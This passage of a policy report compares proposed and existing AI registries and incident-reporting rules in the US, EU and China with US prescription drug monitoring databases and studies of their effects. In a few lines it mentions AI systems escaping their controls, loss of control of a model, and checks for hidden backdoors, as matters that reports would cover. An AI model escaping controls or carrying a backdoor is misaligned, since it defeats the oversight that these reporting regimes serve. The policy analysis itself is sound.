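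Every frontier developer, large or not, would have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident and would face penalties of up to $1 million a day for failing to. The bill counts any unauthorized access to a model's weights and any loss of control of a model as critical safety incidents, even if nobody has been hurt. Commerce would therefore learn of a stolen model while there was still time to act, but New York's office might not. The Hugging Face break-in would very likely count as a loss of control. The bill's exclusion for behavior during tests applies only to the deception category.

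Every three months, large developers would also send the Under Secretary a summary of their assessments of risk from internal use. The weak point is that the Under Secretary, like New York's office, could require more information, such as the name of the user behind each case of misuse, without a legislative vote.

### Who could read and use the reports

Section 4(g)(3) requires the Under Secretary to take "all necessary precautions" to limit incident reports and risk summaries to personnel with "a specific need to know the information". This is broader than the access limits in New York and California, which apply only to reports on internal use. But the bill doesn't specify the purpose for which personnel must need the information, so an official who wants a report for a tax investigation could claim a specific need to know. The rule also doesn't confine "personnel" to the Commerce Department.

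Sections 4(i) and 4(j) of the bill leave the most room for secondary use. Any state attorney general could opt in to receive the reports and then sue developers for breaking the reporting rules, seeking the same penalties as the federal government. The reports could therefore go to fifty enforcement offices. A state attorney general could also use them in a suit under another law, such as a consumer-protection statute, because the bill leaves general state laws in force. Each state's copy would also become subject to that state's public-records law.

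The Under Secretary may set procedures for opting in, including how to transmit the reports securely. That might be enough authority to require each state to promise to use the reports only for safety and not to pass them on. It would be much better for the bill itself to require this promise. Otherwise, a company could argue that the conditions are too weak, or a state could argue that the Under Secretary had no power to impose them.

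When an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours. This requirement is sensible, but the need-to-know rule binds the Under Secretary and not the police, who could treat the report like any other tip.

The bill's public-records exemption, section 5(r), covers only material that the Under Secretary receives under section 5, which requires the very largest developers to hire licensed outside evaluators. It doesn't cover registration, incident reports or risk summaries, which come under section 4. To withhold an incident report from a journalist, Commerce would have to rely on the general exemptions in the Freedom of Information Act, such as the one for confidential business information. Those would probably protect much of a report, but a developer couldn't be sure in advance how much.

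Even section 5(r) may not work as drafted. Since 2009, a new secrecy statute has qualified under the federal Act only if it cites the specific paragraph that allows such exemptions. Section 5(r) cites only the Act as a whole, though this would be easy to fix.

The rest of the bill, which covers the market for outside evaluators, emergency orders and state laws, does not limit secondary use. Commerce could pass a report to another agency whose staff had a need to know, and that agency could use it for any lawful purpose, with no duty to delete it or tell the developer. The Privacy Act would probably give little help to an employee named as a suspect in a report. Its limits on disclosure apply only to records that an agency retrieves by a person's name or other identifier, and Commerce would more likely file these reports by company and date.

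### Where the bill stands

The House referred H.R. 9925 to its Energy and Commerce Committee and its Science, Space, and Technology Committee the day it was introduced, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Neither chamber has passed the bill, and its sponsors are still changing it.

The main dispute is over state laws. As introduced, the bill would stop states from adopting or enforcing any law that imposes "new substantive obligations" on developers in incident reporting, among other areas. It's unclear whether "new" would spare the laws that New York, California and Illinois have already passed. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported that on November 19 Trahan released an outline that would let states keep laws more protective than the federal one. She had not published the new text by the end of the month. A state law that requires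 more reports would presumably count as more protective, but it's harder to say whether one that keeps reports more confidential would.

Time is short, because bills that Congress has not passed by January 3, 2027 will lapse. Democrats will then control both chambers, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The law firm Crowell & Moring expects the new majorities to press for rules on frontier models but thinks divided government makes the timing uncertain (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026).

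Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to report incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. It covers only systems that a company offers to others, and only incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", so it might well not cover a repeat of the Hugging Face break-in. Anthropic has shared a draft bill with members of Congress. It would send incident reports to the Department of Commerce, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). If Congress passed both Lieu's bill and the FRONTIER bill, two departments could hold reports on the same event under different rules.

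### What the government already gets without a statute

The federal government can get access to frontier models without a registry. A June 2026 executive order called for a "voluntary framework" that gives officials access to the top models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaims any licensing requirement. Yet that same month the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models for nearly three weeks, and OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) describes the result as licensing in practice.

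On September 29, President Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean all AI. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year.

The Information reported that, as of early November, the administration was refusing to release information on the testing framework. Outsiders therefore can't tell which officials see the results, how long agencies keep them or who else may ask for them. Officials may have written careful rules on this, but the companies and the public can't hold them to rules they haven't seen. Rules that exist only as internal guidance would also offer little protection against the 2025 order on data sharing.

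A statute would help most here. The need-to-know rule in the FRONTIER bill is vague, but it would be law, so an executive order could not override it. Congress would receive a yearly summary of incidents. The bill would also limit the government's power to suspend models. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a frontier model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, but a first order would normally lapse after 45 days and a final order after 90, unless the Secretary renewed it. The developer could ask for a hearing and challenge a final order in court. No other federal official, including the president, could restrict a model on that ground.

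This last limit is weaker than it looks, because it depends on the reason officials give. If they said they were suspending a model to keep it from foreign buyers, and not because of an imminent catastrophe, they could argue that the bill didn't apply. Anthropic's draft is stricter about who decides, since Commerce would have to ask a federal judge to halt a model, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

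The bill would also require every frontier developer to report, including any that now declines to cooperate. False statements in registration filings would carry a daily penalty, and willful violation of an emergency order could bring up to ten years in prison. A developer that has negotiated informally with the White House would gain a right to a hearing, but it would also have to send written accounts of its worst failures to an office that may share them with prosecutors.

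### Objections to a registry

One objection is that registration leads to licensing. The 2024 proposal says a registry is a separate tool and is "not intended as a 'foot in the door' for excessive regulation", but it also lists rules that a registry could make possible later, including licensing, government audits, restricted access to powerful models and mandatory off switches. Hadfield and colleagues call registration an important foundational step wherever policymakers want licensing. Their scheme already partly resembles licensing, because nobody may use an unregistered model and the minimum penalty for a deceptive filing is removal from the registry.

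The prediction that registries make licensing easier therefore seems right. It is less convincing as an argument against having a registry, because a legislature would still have to vote for licensing. The FRONTIER bill gives the Under Secretary no power to refuse a registration because a model is unsafe. In June 2026 the government blocked a release without having a registry, which suggests that avoiding a registry does little to prevent licensing.

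A registry would also be a target for spies. The proposers reply that it should hold only descriptions, never the models or training data, and that a secure office should run it. Kolt and colleagues would go further and give each agency only the kind of report it has the skill and security to handle. These safeguards suit a single office with few readers but fit the FRONTIER bill poorly, because each state that opts in adds another copy of reports that may describe how somebody stole a model or how an AI system escaped its controls. A foreign intelligence service would only need to break into the least secure copy.

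The 2024 proposal limits the burden on developers by requesting existing information, grouping similar models into one entry and aligning the forms with those of other countries. Filling in such a form is trivial for a company that spends billions on training. The FRONTIER bill would require much more, including annual audits and, for the largest developers, an outside evaluator's report at least every six months. These costs are still small relative to the companies' budgets, and the bill does not cover most smaller ones.

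Developers may also test less if they have to report the results. Kolt and colleagues raise this problem, and the minimal design makes it worse by requiring developers to report the results of whatever tests they run without requiring them to run any. A company that looks hard for dangerous behavior would give the government a longer list of problems than one that doesn't. Kolt and colleagues suggest a safe harbor, which would protect companies from legal liability for what they report. The FRONTIER bill would make licensed evaluators immune from most lawsuits over a catastrophe caused by a model they had assessed, but it offers no such protection to developers who report their own failures.

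## The EU database and China's filing system

The European Union and China already have laws that require AI companies to report to a central office. Under the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since 2024, companies that sell AI for sensitive uses such as hiring or policing must enter each system in an EU database. Companies that train the largest general-purpose models must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive. China has required companies to file certain algorithms with its internet regulator since 2022, and generative AI services since 2023.

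The Digital Omnibus amended the AI Act on July 27, 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). It left the articles on registration, notification and confidentiality unchanged, but shortened some database entries, postponed the rules on high-risk AI and gave the Commission's AI Office new powers.

### The public part of the EU database

The database covers AI systems, meaning products with a particular use, but not the models they run on. A system is high-risk if its use appears in an annex to the Act, which includes recruitment, exam grading, credit scoring, welfare decisions, policing and border control. The provider, usually the company that developed the system, must register it before putting it on the market. Public authorities that use such a system must also register, but private companies don't have to, so the database should eventually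 show that a city's welfare office uses a particular scoring tool but not that a bank does. A provider that fails to register a high-risk system can be fined up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

Anyone can read most entries. They name the provider and give the system's purpose, the data it uses, roughly how it works and the countries where it is available. Public authorities add summaries of their assessments of the system's effects on fundamental rights and data protection. The current text in the European Commission's *Article 71* allows personal data in the database only as far as necessary, and specifies the names and contact details of the people responsible for registering a system. The database has no field for people whom a system has scored or rejected, so nobody can misuse it to find them.

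Entries about tests in real-world conditions are an exception. Unless the company agrees to publish them, only the Commission and the market surveillance authorities (the national regulators that enforce the Act) can read them.

Providers can also decide for themselves that a system on the annex's list isn't high-risk, for example because it only performs a narrow procedural task, but they still have to register it. The Commission proposed dropping this duty, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, but the legislators kept it. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) describes registration of these systems as "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability". Yet it deletes the field in which providers summarized their grounds for the exemption. The public, including job applicants rejected by such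 a system, will see which exemption a provider claims but not why the provider thinks it applies. Regulators can still demand the full assessment.

The database will take years to fill. The Omnibus postponed the rules that define these high-risk systems until December 2, 2027. The registration article has nominally applied since August 2026, but there is nothing to register as high-risk until the definition applies. The Commission's page for the *High-Risk AI Systems Database* still carries the label "POC", presumably for "proof of concept". Systems already on the market in December 2027 will stay outside the rules unless their design changes significantly, so an old résumé filter could remain unregistered indefinitely. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

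### What police and migration authorities enter

Systems for policing, migration, asylum and border control go into a section of the EU database that the public can't read, and their entries are shorter. Statewatch, a group that monitors policing and civil liberties in Europe, marks the omitted fields in its *Annex II*. An entry gives the provider's name and contact details, the system's name and purpose, whether it is still in service, and the countries where it is available. It omits the data the system uses, how it works, the instructions for use and the summaries of impact assessments. If the provider claims that the system isn't high-risk, the entry also omits which exemption the provider relies on.

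According to recital 131 of the AI Act, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, only the Commission and the market surveillance authorities may read the EU database's restricted section on police and immigration systems, and each national authority sees only its own country's part. Member states must appoint their data protection regulator, or a body with the same guarantees of independence, as the market surveillance authority for these systems. Under Article 78, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a police or immigration authority that builds its own system keeps the technical documentation on its premises, where regulators with security clearance can consult it or ask for a copy.

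An asylum seeker can't look up whether the authorities have registered a system for assessing claims like theirs. The usual argument for this secrecy is that criminals could evade police tools if they knew how the tools worked. That would justify hiding technical details, but these entries don't contain any. Publishing only a system's name and purpose seems less dangerous.

### Notifying the Commission about the largest models

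Article 52 covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in the US laws. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. Since companies plan their computing power in advance, the Commission can learn of a model while training is still under way.

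The notification must show that the model meets the threshold. The provider may argue that the model still poses no systemic risk, and the Commission may reject that argument. The Commission can also designate a model itself, for example after an alert from its panel of independent scientists. It must publish and update a list of the designated models, while protecting trade secrets.

This track collects much less than the US proposals for a model registry would. Developers must keep detailed technical documentation, but they send it to the AI Office only on request. The Commission therefore can't easily compare models, but it also holds fewer secrets that it could leak or pass on.

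### Reporting serious incidents

Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority of the country where the incident happened. An incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to any of the following:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- serious harm to property or the environment;
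- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights.

Providers have 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it, but only ten if it may have caused a death and two if it disrupted critical infrastructure. Unlike the US definitions, the EU definition of an incident includes violations of fundamental rights, so a recruitment tool that unlawfully rejected women could be reportable even if nobody was injured. The regulator must pass such reports to the national bodies that protect those rights. Like registration, incident reporting will have little practical effect before December 2027.

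Under the Omnibus, some of these reports go to the AI Office instead. The office will supervise most systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, as well as systems built into very large online platforms. It must promptly forward the relevant information to the regulator in the country where the provider or its legal representative is based.

Article 55 separately requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. The EU's voluntary code of practice for these models calls for signatories to report serious cybersecurity breaches, including the theft of a model's weights, within five days, whereas New York requires developers to report a theft only after someone has been hurt.

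### Limits on reusing European records

Article 78 requires the Commission, national regulators and everyone else who applies the Act to protect trade secrets, investigations and national security. Authorities may request only data that is strictly necessary, and must delete it once they no longer need it for its original purpose. New York's act and the FRONTIER bill contain no such duty to delete.

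Article 78 has large exceptions. It doesn't affect the authorities' existing rights to exchange information with one another, or a company's duty to provide information under national criminal law. The Commission and member states may also share confidential information with regulators outside the EU that have signed confidentiality arrangements.

The Omnibus also added a use limit. Officials may use information that the AI Office collects under its new supervisory powers "only for the purpose of this Regulation". The recitals add that officials need the company's agreement to use information from AI Act cases to enforce the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, and vice versa. The use limit covers information collected under Article 75a, which governs investigations, inspections and demands for documents, but incident reports reach the office under other articles. A company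 can therefore be surer about how officials will use documents that inspectors copied than about how they will use a report it sent in itself, which seems backward if the aim is to encourage candid reports.

The Act explicitly allows one kind of reuse. National bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, may obtain any documentation that market surveillance authorities hold under the Act, if they need it for their work. The Omnibus requires the rights bodies to request it from those authorities, though they keep any power they already had to ask companies directly.

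Personal data has a further protection, known as purpose limitation. Organizations may collect it only for specified, explicit purposes and may not reuse it in ways incompatible with those purposes. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies this rule to companies and most public bodies, and a parallel regulation applies it to EU institutions, including the Commission, which is legally responsible for the database.

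To decide whether a new purpose is compatible, the organization has to consider how closely it relates to the original one, the context in which it collected the data, how sensitive the data is, how the reuse could affect the person, and safeguards such as encryption. Research, statistics and archiving in the public interest generally count as compatible if safeguards are in place.

Reusing personal data for an incompatible purpose is lawful if the person consents or if legislation authorizes it. The legislation must be a necessary and proportionate way to protect an interest such as public security or the prosecution of crime. EU legislators authorized such reuse when they opened Eurodac, a database of asylum seekers' fingerprints, to the police. A separate directive lets police use data from one criminal investigation for another law enforcement purpose if the law authorizes it and the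 use is necessary and proportionate.

So purpose limitation restrains officials more than legislators. A regulator can't decide on its own to offer its incident files to immigration officers, but a parliament can pass a law allowing it. This protection is still stronger than that of the US Privacy Act, which has a "routine use" exception, because in Europe an incompatible use needs legislation, and a court can strike that legislation down as disproportionate.

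The Omnibus states that the AI Act leaves these data protection laws intact, apart from narrow provisions on detecting bias and supervised testing. The laws protect people rather than companies, so an engineer named in an incident report could rely on purpose limitation, but a developer worried about its trade secrets would have to rely on Article 78.

### China's algorithm filings

China started with recommendation algorithms, which decide what videos, news or products a user sees. The rules, which took effect in March 2022, also cover algorithms that rank search results or assign work, such as dispatching delivery drivers, according to the Chinese law firm Han Kun. A company has to file if its service has "public opinion properties" or "social mobilization capabilities", meaning that it could influence what the public thinks or help people to organize.

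*SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* (Bit Wise, 2024) quotes the filing article, which gives providers ten working days after launching a service to submit their name, the form and field of the service, the type of algorithm, a self-assessment report and the information they intend to make public. Providers must also carry out a security assessment. China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), receives the filings. It published the first 30 filings in August 2022, including those for algorithms from Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2022).

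Rules that took effect in January 2023 extended the filing duty to "deep synthesis", meaning software that generates text, images, audio or video. In August 2023 the interim measures on generative AI repeated the duty for public-facing services. All three sets of rules use nearly the same wording, so a reader would expect a chatbot company to fill in the same form as a video app.

### What a generative AI company files

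In practice, a chatbot company has to make two filings. Chinese lawyers who had guided companies through the process told Bit Wise, a pseudonymous contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk, that the original algorithm filing was largely a formality. The second filing, for public-facing generative AI services, is much harder, and the regulations don't describe it as a separate procedure.

For the second filing, a company submits a security self-assessment, its user agreement, its rules for labeling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. It also gives officials test accounts so they can try the model before launch. If the officials dislike the answers, the company adjusts the model and they test it again. The process has no official failing grade, but a company can be stuck in it for a long time.

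A national standard in effect since November 2025, translated in CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026), sets out what the self-assessment should cover. Before collecting training data from a source, a company must sample it, and may not use it if more than 5 percent of the content is "illegal and unhealthy". At least 90 percent of sampled outputs must be free of all 31 listed types of risk. The model must refuse questions that are obviously extreme or obviously try to elicit illegal content, and answer all others, so a company can't pass by blocking every sensitive topic.

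Some of the standard's requirements are not about politics. Companies must have records of users' permission before training on what they typed, obtain consent for personal information in training data, and check the model for hidden backdoors. The February 2024 technical document on which the standard is based begins its list of risks with violations of "core socialist values", such as inciting people to subvert state power, and then covers discrimination, commercial misconduct and violations of other people's rights. CSET doubts that companies will follow the stricter provisions because they compete fiercely and update their models quickly.

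### Who sees the filings and how many there are

Companies file with the CAC's provincial offices, which pass documents to the central office and, in some provinces, may test the models themselves. Lawyers told Bit Wise that the CAC had outsourced some testing to other institutions, but the lawyers could not identify them. It is less clear what the police see. In 2023 the authorities temporarily used an older security assessment that also involved the police. Bit Wise concluded that the CAC alone now enforces the generative AI filing. But the CAC says it does this work with unnamed "relevant departments", and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security helped draft the national standard.

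China's 2023 measures require officials to keep the trade secrets and personal information they learn confidential and not to pass them on illegally, which leaves room for lawful transfers within the government. China's personal information law also limits state bodies' handling of personal information to what their statutory duties require, but most of what companies file describes products rather than people.

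By October 31, 2026, 1,245 generative AI services had completed the national filing, according to the latest CAC notice, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Another 955 applications that run on an already filed model had completed a simpler registration with local offices. At the end of 2025 the totals were 748 and 435, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). Recommendation algorithms are on a separate list.

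The CAC publishes a list of the services that have passed, and an application must display the name and filing number of the model it uses. Self-assessments, test results and unsuccessful filings stay private. ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados en el país* (2026) notes that the number of registered services doesn't show how many models or companies China has.

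Even so, outsiders can learn a lot from the lists. In *China's AI Landscape*, Qian analyzed more than 6,000 records of generative models and deep synthesis algorithms and found that private companies, not the state, dominate development. But the records have large gaps. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models share one entry because companies rarely file updates. The system also leaves out internal use, military research and services abroad. A government worried about dangerous capabilities would want to know about new versions and internal use first. Qian attributes the gaps to the system's purpose, which is to monitor AI's effect on public discourse and social stability within China.

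### Content control as a declared purpose

Controlling content is one of the declared purposes of China's rules. The 2023 measures require generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that would subvert state power, and whether a service must file depends on its influence over public opinion. In a 2023 study for the Carnegie Endowment, Sheehan calls information control a central goal of all three sets of rules. When the CAC uses a filing to make a chatbot avoid a political subject, this is not secondary use or function creep, because the CAC collected the filing for that purpose.

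In Europe, by contrast, an official who used the AI database to police political speech would depart from the Act's stated aims of protecting health, safety and fundamental rights. But because the protection that purpose limitation offers depends on the purpose the legislator chose, confining Chinese officials to their registry's declared purpose would not stop them from censoring a chatbot.

Many critics of Chinese censorship would support the system's other aims. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* traces the 2022 rules to worries about echo chambers, hidden manipulation and users' lack of control over what algorithms show them. The rules also restrict price discrimination, let users turn off personalized recommendations and protect workers scheduled by algorithms.

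Chinese officials present the filing as support for the industry as well as oversight of it. The CAC's notice gives its aim as promoting the innovative development and regulated use of generative AI. In August 2024 the CAC's head, Zhuang Rongwen, promised "inclusive and prudent yet agile governance", a smoother filing process and lower costs for companies. The rapid growth of the list is consistent with that account. Beijing's city government also puts the filings to a harmless secondary use, as a measure of the city's standing. Its *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide* (2026) reports that the city has more than 200 filed models, 30 percent of the national total.

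Scholars disagree about how strict the system is. Angela Huyue Zhang, a legal scholar, writes that many AI firms only have to file their security assessments with local CAC offices and don't need a license before launching. Sheehan found that regulators treated registration more like licensing, withholding acceptance until they were satisfied with a model's safety and security. Bit Wise's interviews support Sheehan on public-facing chatbots, since officials test these before launch and can keep them offline. Zhang's description fits the older algorithm filing better. Both accounts are more than two years old, and the lawyers described procedures that changed every few months.

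Enforcement also reaches well beyond the filed services. In July 2026 the CAC announced that the first phase of a campaign against AI misuse had dealt with more than 14,000 AI products that broke the rules and removed over six million pieces of illegal information, according to a bulletin from the law firm Merits & Tree. There were more than six times as many of these products as services and applications on the lists in October, though many of the products may have broken rules unrelated to filing.

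The change from filing to licensing is closer to function creep than the censorship is. In 2022 companies notified the regulator after launching a service. By 2024 a chatbot company had to let officials test its model and wait for their approval, although the filing article in the 2023 measures was essentially the same as the old one. One lawyer told Bit Wise that "Practice started first, and then formal law-making may follow later." The purpose stayed the same, but the regulator gained the power to keep a product off the market, a change no published rule had openly proposed.

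## Prescription databases and their results

AI registries are too new to show what mandatory reporting achieves, so prescription databases are a better test. Every US state has one, officially called a prescription drug monitoring program (PDMP), and researchers have studied for more than a decade whether these databases change what doctors prescribe and how many people die of overdoses.

### From the pharmacy counter to the database

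Louisiana pharmacies that dispense oxycodone, a strong opioid painkiller, must send the details to the state electronically by the next business day, under the Louisiana Administrative Code's *Reporting of Prescription Monitoring Information*. Pharmacies use a standard format, so the fields vary little between states. California's database records the drug, strength, quantity, days' supply, date, prescriber, pharmacy and payment method, according to *Algorithmic opacity in opioid risk scoring and the need for transparent AI regulation* (Wang, Stofer and colleagues, 2026). A doctor who looks up a patient also sees their name, date of birth and address. The Minnesota Legislature requires pharmacies to tell patients about the reporting duty but not to get their consent.

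Federal law sorts controlled drugs into five schedules. California's prescription database covers all but Schedule I, which is for drugs with no accepted medical use, such as heroin. States can add other drugs. In May 2024 Utah put gabapentin, a nerve-pain drug that federal law doesn't control, on its own Schedule V. A month later Michigan told pharmacies to stop reporting it. Both notices appear in *Technical PDMP Reporting*, a forum run by NASCSA, an association of state drug-control officials.

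Louisiana's rule covers any drug that the program decides to monitor, and the prescription database has grown as a result. Pharmacies reported 12.3 million prescriptions in 2016, nearly all for controlled drugs. In 2024 they reported 14.5 million, although the number for controlled drugs had fallen to 9.7 million, according to the state's *Prescription Monitoring Program (PMP) Advisory Council Update* (2025). About a third of the 2024 prescriptions were therefore for drugs that aren't legally controlled.

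Doctors and pharmacists can then look the patient up. The Louisiana Administrative Code's *Mandatory Access and Review of Prescription Monitoring Program Data* requires prescribers to check the database before first prescribing an opioid to a patient, and at least every 90 days if the prescriptions continue for longer than that. Hospice and terminally ill patients are exempt. Police and federal agencies can also get the records, under rules that vary widely by state.

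In many clinics, the medical-records software now queries the prescription database automatically. The Louisiana Board of Pharmacy (2025) counted 3.9 million requests from such systems in June 2025, about four times the number of prescriptions that pharmacies reported in an average month that year. The software must be checking many patients who receive no monitored drug, or checking the same patients repeatedly. A request also doesn't mean that a doctor read the result.

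Some doctors have had access to a state database since 1990, but states began to exchange records electronically only in 2010, according to the PDMP Training and Technical Assistance Center's *Interstate PDMP Access and Data Sharing Alignment* (2021). Many now send queries through a hub run by the National Association of Boards of Pharmacy. States still differ in which users they recognize, how they match records to patients and how long they keep them, but more than 40 states and territories use the same private software vendor, according to Bamboo Health's *NarxCare Frequently Asked Questions*.

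### From paper forms to every state

New York started the first prescription drug monitoring program in 1918, for drugs including opium, cocaine and heroin, and ended it three years later, according to *Racial and Ethnic Differences in the Effects of Prescription Drug Monitoring Program Laws* (Joshi, Jent and colleagues, 2025). Later programs also ran on paper. Several states had "triplicate" systems, and some lasted into the early 2000s. A doctor prescribing a Schedule II drug, the most tightly controlled kind that a pharmacy can dispense, filled in a form with one copy for the doctor's files, one for the pharmacy and one for the state.

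Law enforcement agencies developed the early prescription drug monitoring programs (PDMPs) to help with investigations, and some states prohibited doctors from looking at the data. Most states later moved to electronic reports from pharmacies and gave doctors access, so medical care was the secondary use of these records. The PDMP Training and Technical Assistance Center's *PDMP Policies and Capabilities 2024 Assessment Results* still describes enforcing drug laws as the programs' primary objective, but says that the focus has increasingly shifted to patient care.

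The number of programs grew quickly as opioid deaths rose in the 2000s. They were fairly cheap to start. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Prescription Drug Monitoring Programs* (2016), a state paid between $450,000 and $1.5 million, and federal grants from the Department of Justice and a second program helped to cover the cost. By the end of 2013 every state except Missouri had passed a law authorizing a program. Missouri's legislature held out until 2021 because some members objected on privacy grounds. Until then, St. Louis County ran its own database, which many other counties joined.

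### The duty to check

At first most states let doctors decide whether to use the database, and few used it. In the first year of Florida's program, fewer than one in ten physicians created a login. Two years after Rhode Island opened its database to prescribers, officials estimated that prescribers checked it for only 10 percent of prescriptions. Both figures come from *The Effect of Prescription Drug Monitoring Programs on Opioid Utilization in Medicare* (Buchmueller and Carey, 2017).

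New York began requiring prescribers to check its database in 2013. Daily queries rose from fewer than 400 to more than 40,000, and the number of registered users increased fourteenfold. Other states' early mandates were much narrower. Oklahoma's applied only to methadone, Louisiana's only to pain clinics, and those in Nevada, Delaware and Ohio only when the prescriber already suspected the patient. By 2019, 40 states had some form of mandate, according to *Prescription drug monitoring programs and perioperative opioid prescribing and adverse events*.

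Minnesota has a broad mandate to search its prescription database, but some clinicians don't search it. *Prescription Drug Monitoring Program Reminder Emails, Program Use, and Prescribing* (Sacarny, Avilova and colleagues, 2025) reports that clinicians who never searched the database wrote 32 percent of opioid prescriptions in 2023, and that a fifth of those clinicians didn't have an account.

### Effects on prescribing

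Buchmueller and Carey tested whether prescription databases work better when checking them is mandatory. They used 2007 to 2013 drug claims from Medicare, the federal health insurance program for older and disabled people, to compare changes in states that adopted a database or a mandate with changes in states that didn't. In the 17 states that set up databases without requiring anyone to check them, they found no effect on signs of opioid misuse.

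In the ten states with mandates, the share of patients who got opioids from five or more prescribers fell by 8 percent, and the share who used five or more pharmacies fell by more than 15 percent. The broadest mandates had the largest effects on excessive quantities. Mandates had no effect on prescriptions for statins and antidepressants, which suggests that the laws caused the change, rather than a general improvement in care. Ukert and Polsky (2023) also found, using commercial insurance data, that only the broadest mandates reduced opioid prescribing after emergency visits.

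Some patients avoided the mandates. Buchmueller and Carey found that residents of states with mandates got more of their opioids from prescribers in other states. States shared little data at the time, so an out-of-state doctor usually would not see the patient's home-state record.

Doctors may have prescribed less because they saw suspicious histories, which is the obvious explanation, or because logging in to the database was too much trouble. Alpert, Dykstra and Jacobson (2022), in *Hassle Costs versus Information*, separated the two effects using emergency departments, where patients can't choose their doctor, in Kentucky, which adopted a broad mandate in 2012. Patients with no recent opioid prescriptions have nothing in the database that would worry a doctor, so if doctors also prescribe less to them after a mandate, the likely reason is the trouble of logging in. Any additional fall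 in prescribing to patients who do have a history, compared with others who have the same kind of diagnosis, measures the effect of the information.

By this method, 69 percent of the reduction in prescribing came from the hassle and 31 percent from the information. The split depends on the assumption that the hassle deters doctors equally for both kinds of patient. For patients without an opioid history, the hassle left prescribing for fractures unchanged but greatly reduced it for low back pain, where opioids are usually a poor choice. The study didn't measure pain, so it doesn't show how many patients went without relief they needed.

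This result fits the history. The triplicate forms took doctors a lot of time and reduced opioid use considerably, while the first electronic databases required no work from doctors and had very little effect. The result also means automatic queries like Louisiana's could weaken the mandates by removing the hassle. Alpert and colleagues raise this possibility, but they also cite a study that found fewer opioid deaths in states that linked their databases to medical records.

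The best recent test is a randomized trial in Minnesota by Sacarny and colleagues, with 7,872 clinicians who prescribed controlled drugs but were not following the state's rules on the database. A third received emails about their legal duty to use it, a third received emails about its clinical benefits, and a third received nothing. Within 60 days, 38 percent of the first group had corrected the problem, for example by opening an account or running a search, compared with 26 percent of the second group and 12 percent of those who received no email. The effect lasted at least seven months.

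Clinicians in all three groups supplied about the same amount of opioids and wrote a similar number of risky prescriptions, such as high doses or opioids combined with sedatives. This may be partly because the emails led to few searches, with the legal email adding an average of about 0.6 per clinician over the 60 days. The trial is therefore weak evidence of what would happen if these clinicians checked every patient, but it does show that a state can greatly improve compliance on paper without affecting care.

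### Effects on deaths

The evidence on deaths is much weaker. Buchmueller and Carey found slightly fewer opioid poisonings under mandates, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance. *Association Between Prescription Drug Monitoring Programs and Nonfatal and Fatal Drug Overdoses* (Fink, Schleimer and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 17 studies. Of the ten that examined whether fatal overdoses changed after a state started a database, three found a decrease, six found no change and one found an increase. All six studies that used data from every state found no change. The review concluded that the evidence was largely insufficient to show an increase or a decrease.

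A database might increase some deaths if patients who lose access to pills turn to heroin or illegally made fentanyl, a much stronger opioid. In the review by Fink and colleagues, three of six studies found more heroin deaths after a database began, and the other three found no significant change. Another systematic review, *The effectiveness of prescription drug monitoring programs at reducing opioid-related harms*, covered four studies of heroin deaths, none of which found a link to databases after adjusting for other factors.

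Later studies tend to suggest that some people switched from prescription opioids to other drugs. *Systematic Evaluation of State Policy Interventions Targeting the US Opioid Epidemic, 2007-2018* found that laws restricting supply were associated with less misuse of prescription opioids and fewer deaths from natural opioids, a group that includes common painkillers. But deaths from heroin, synthetic opioids and cocaine rose after states adopted database-access laws and some other opioid policies.

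Joshi and colleagues studied overdose deaths in 1,340 counties from 2013 to 2020, when the number of states with mandates rose, by their count, from 2 to 36. Mandates were associated with 15 percent more opioid deaths overall. Deaths from drugs like oxycodone, which prescription databases are supposed to prevent, were 2 percent lower, a difference statistically indistinguishable from zero. Opioid deaths were 14 percent higher among white people, 23 percent higher among Black people and 32 percent higher among Hispanic people. Deaths from drugs like oxycodone were also higher among Black and Hispanic people, by 11 and 14 percent.

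These are large effects, but the mandates may not have caused all of them, because fentanyl spread across the country in the same years. The study adjusts for other drug laws, demographics and local trends but has no direct measure of the fentanyl supply, so if a state passed a mandate just as fentanyl arrived, the study would overstate the mandate's harm. The finding that mandates did not reduce deaths from prescription-type opioids overall is probably more reliable.

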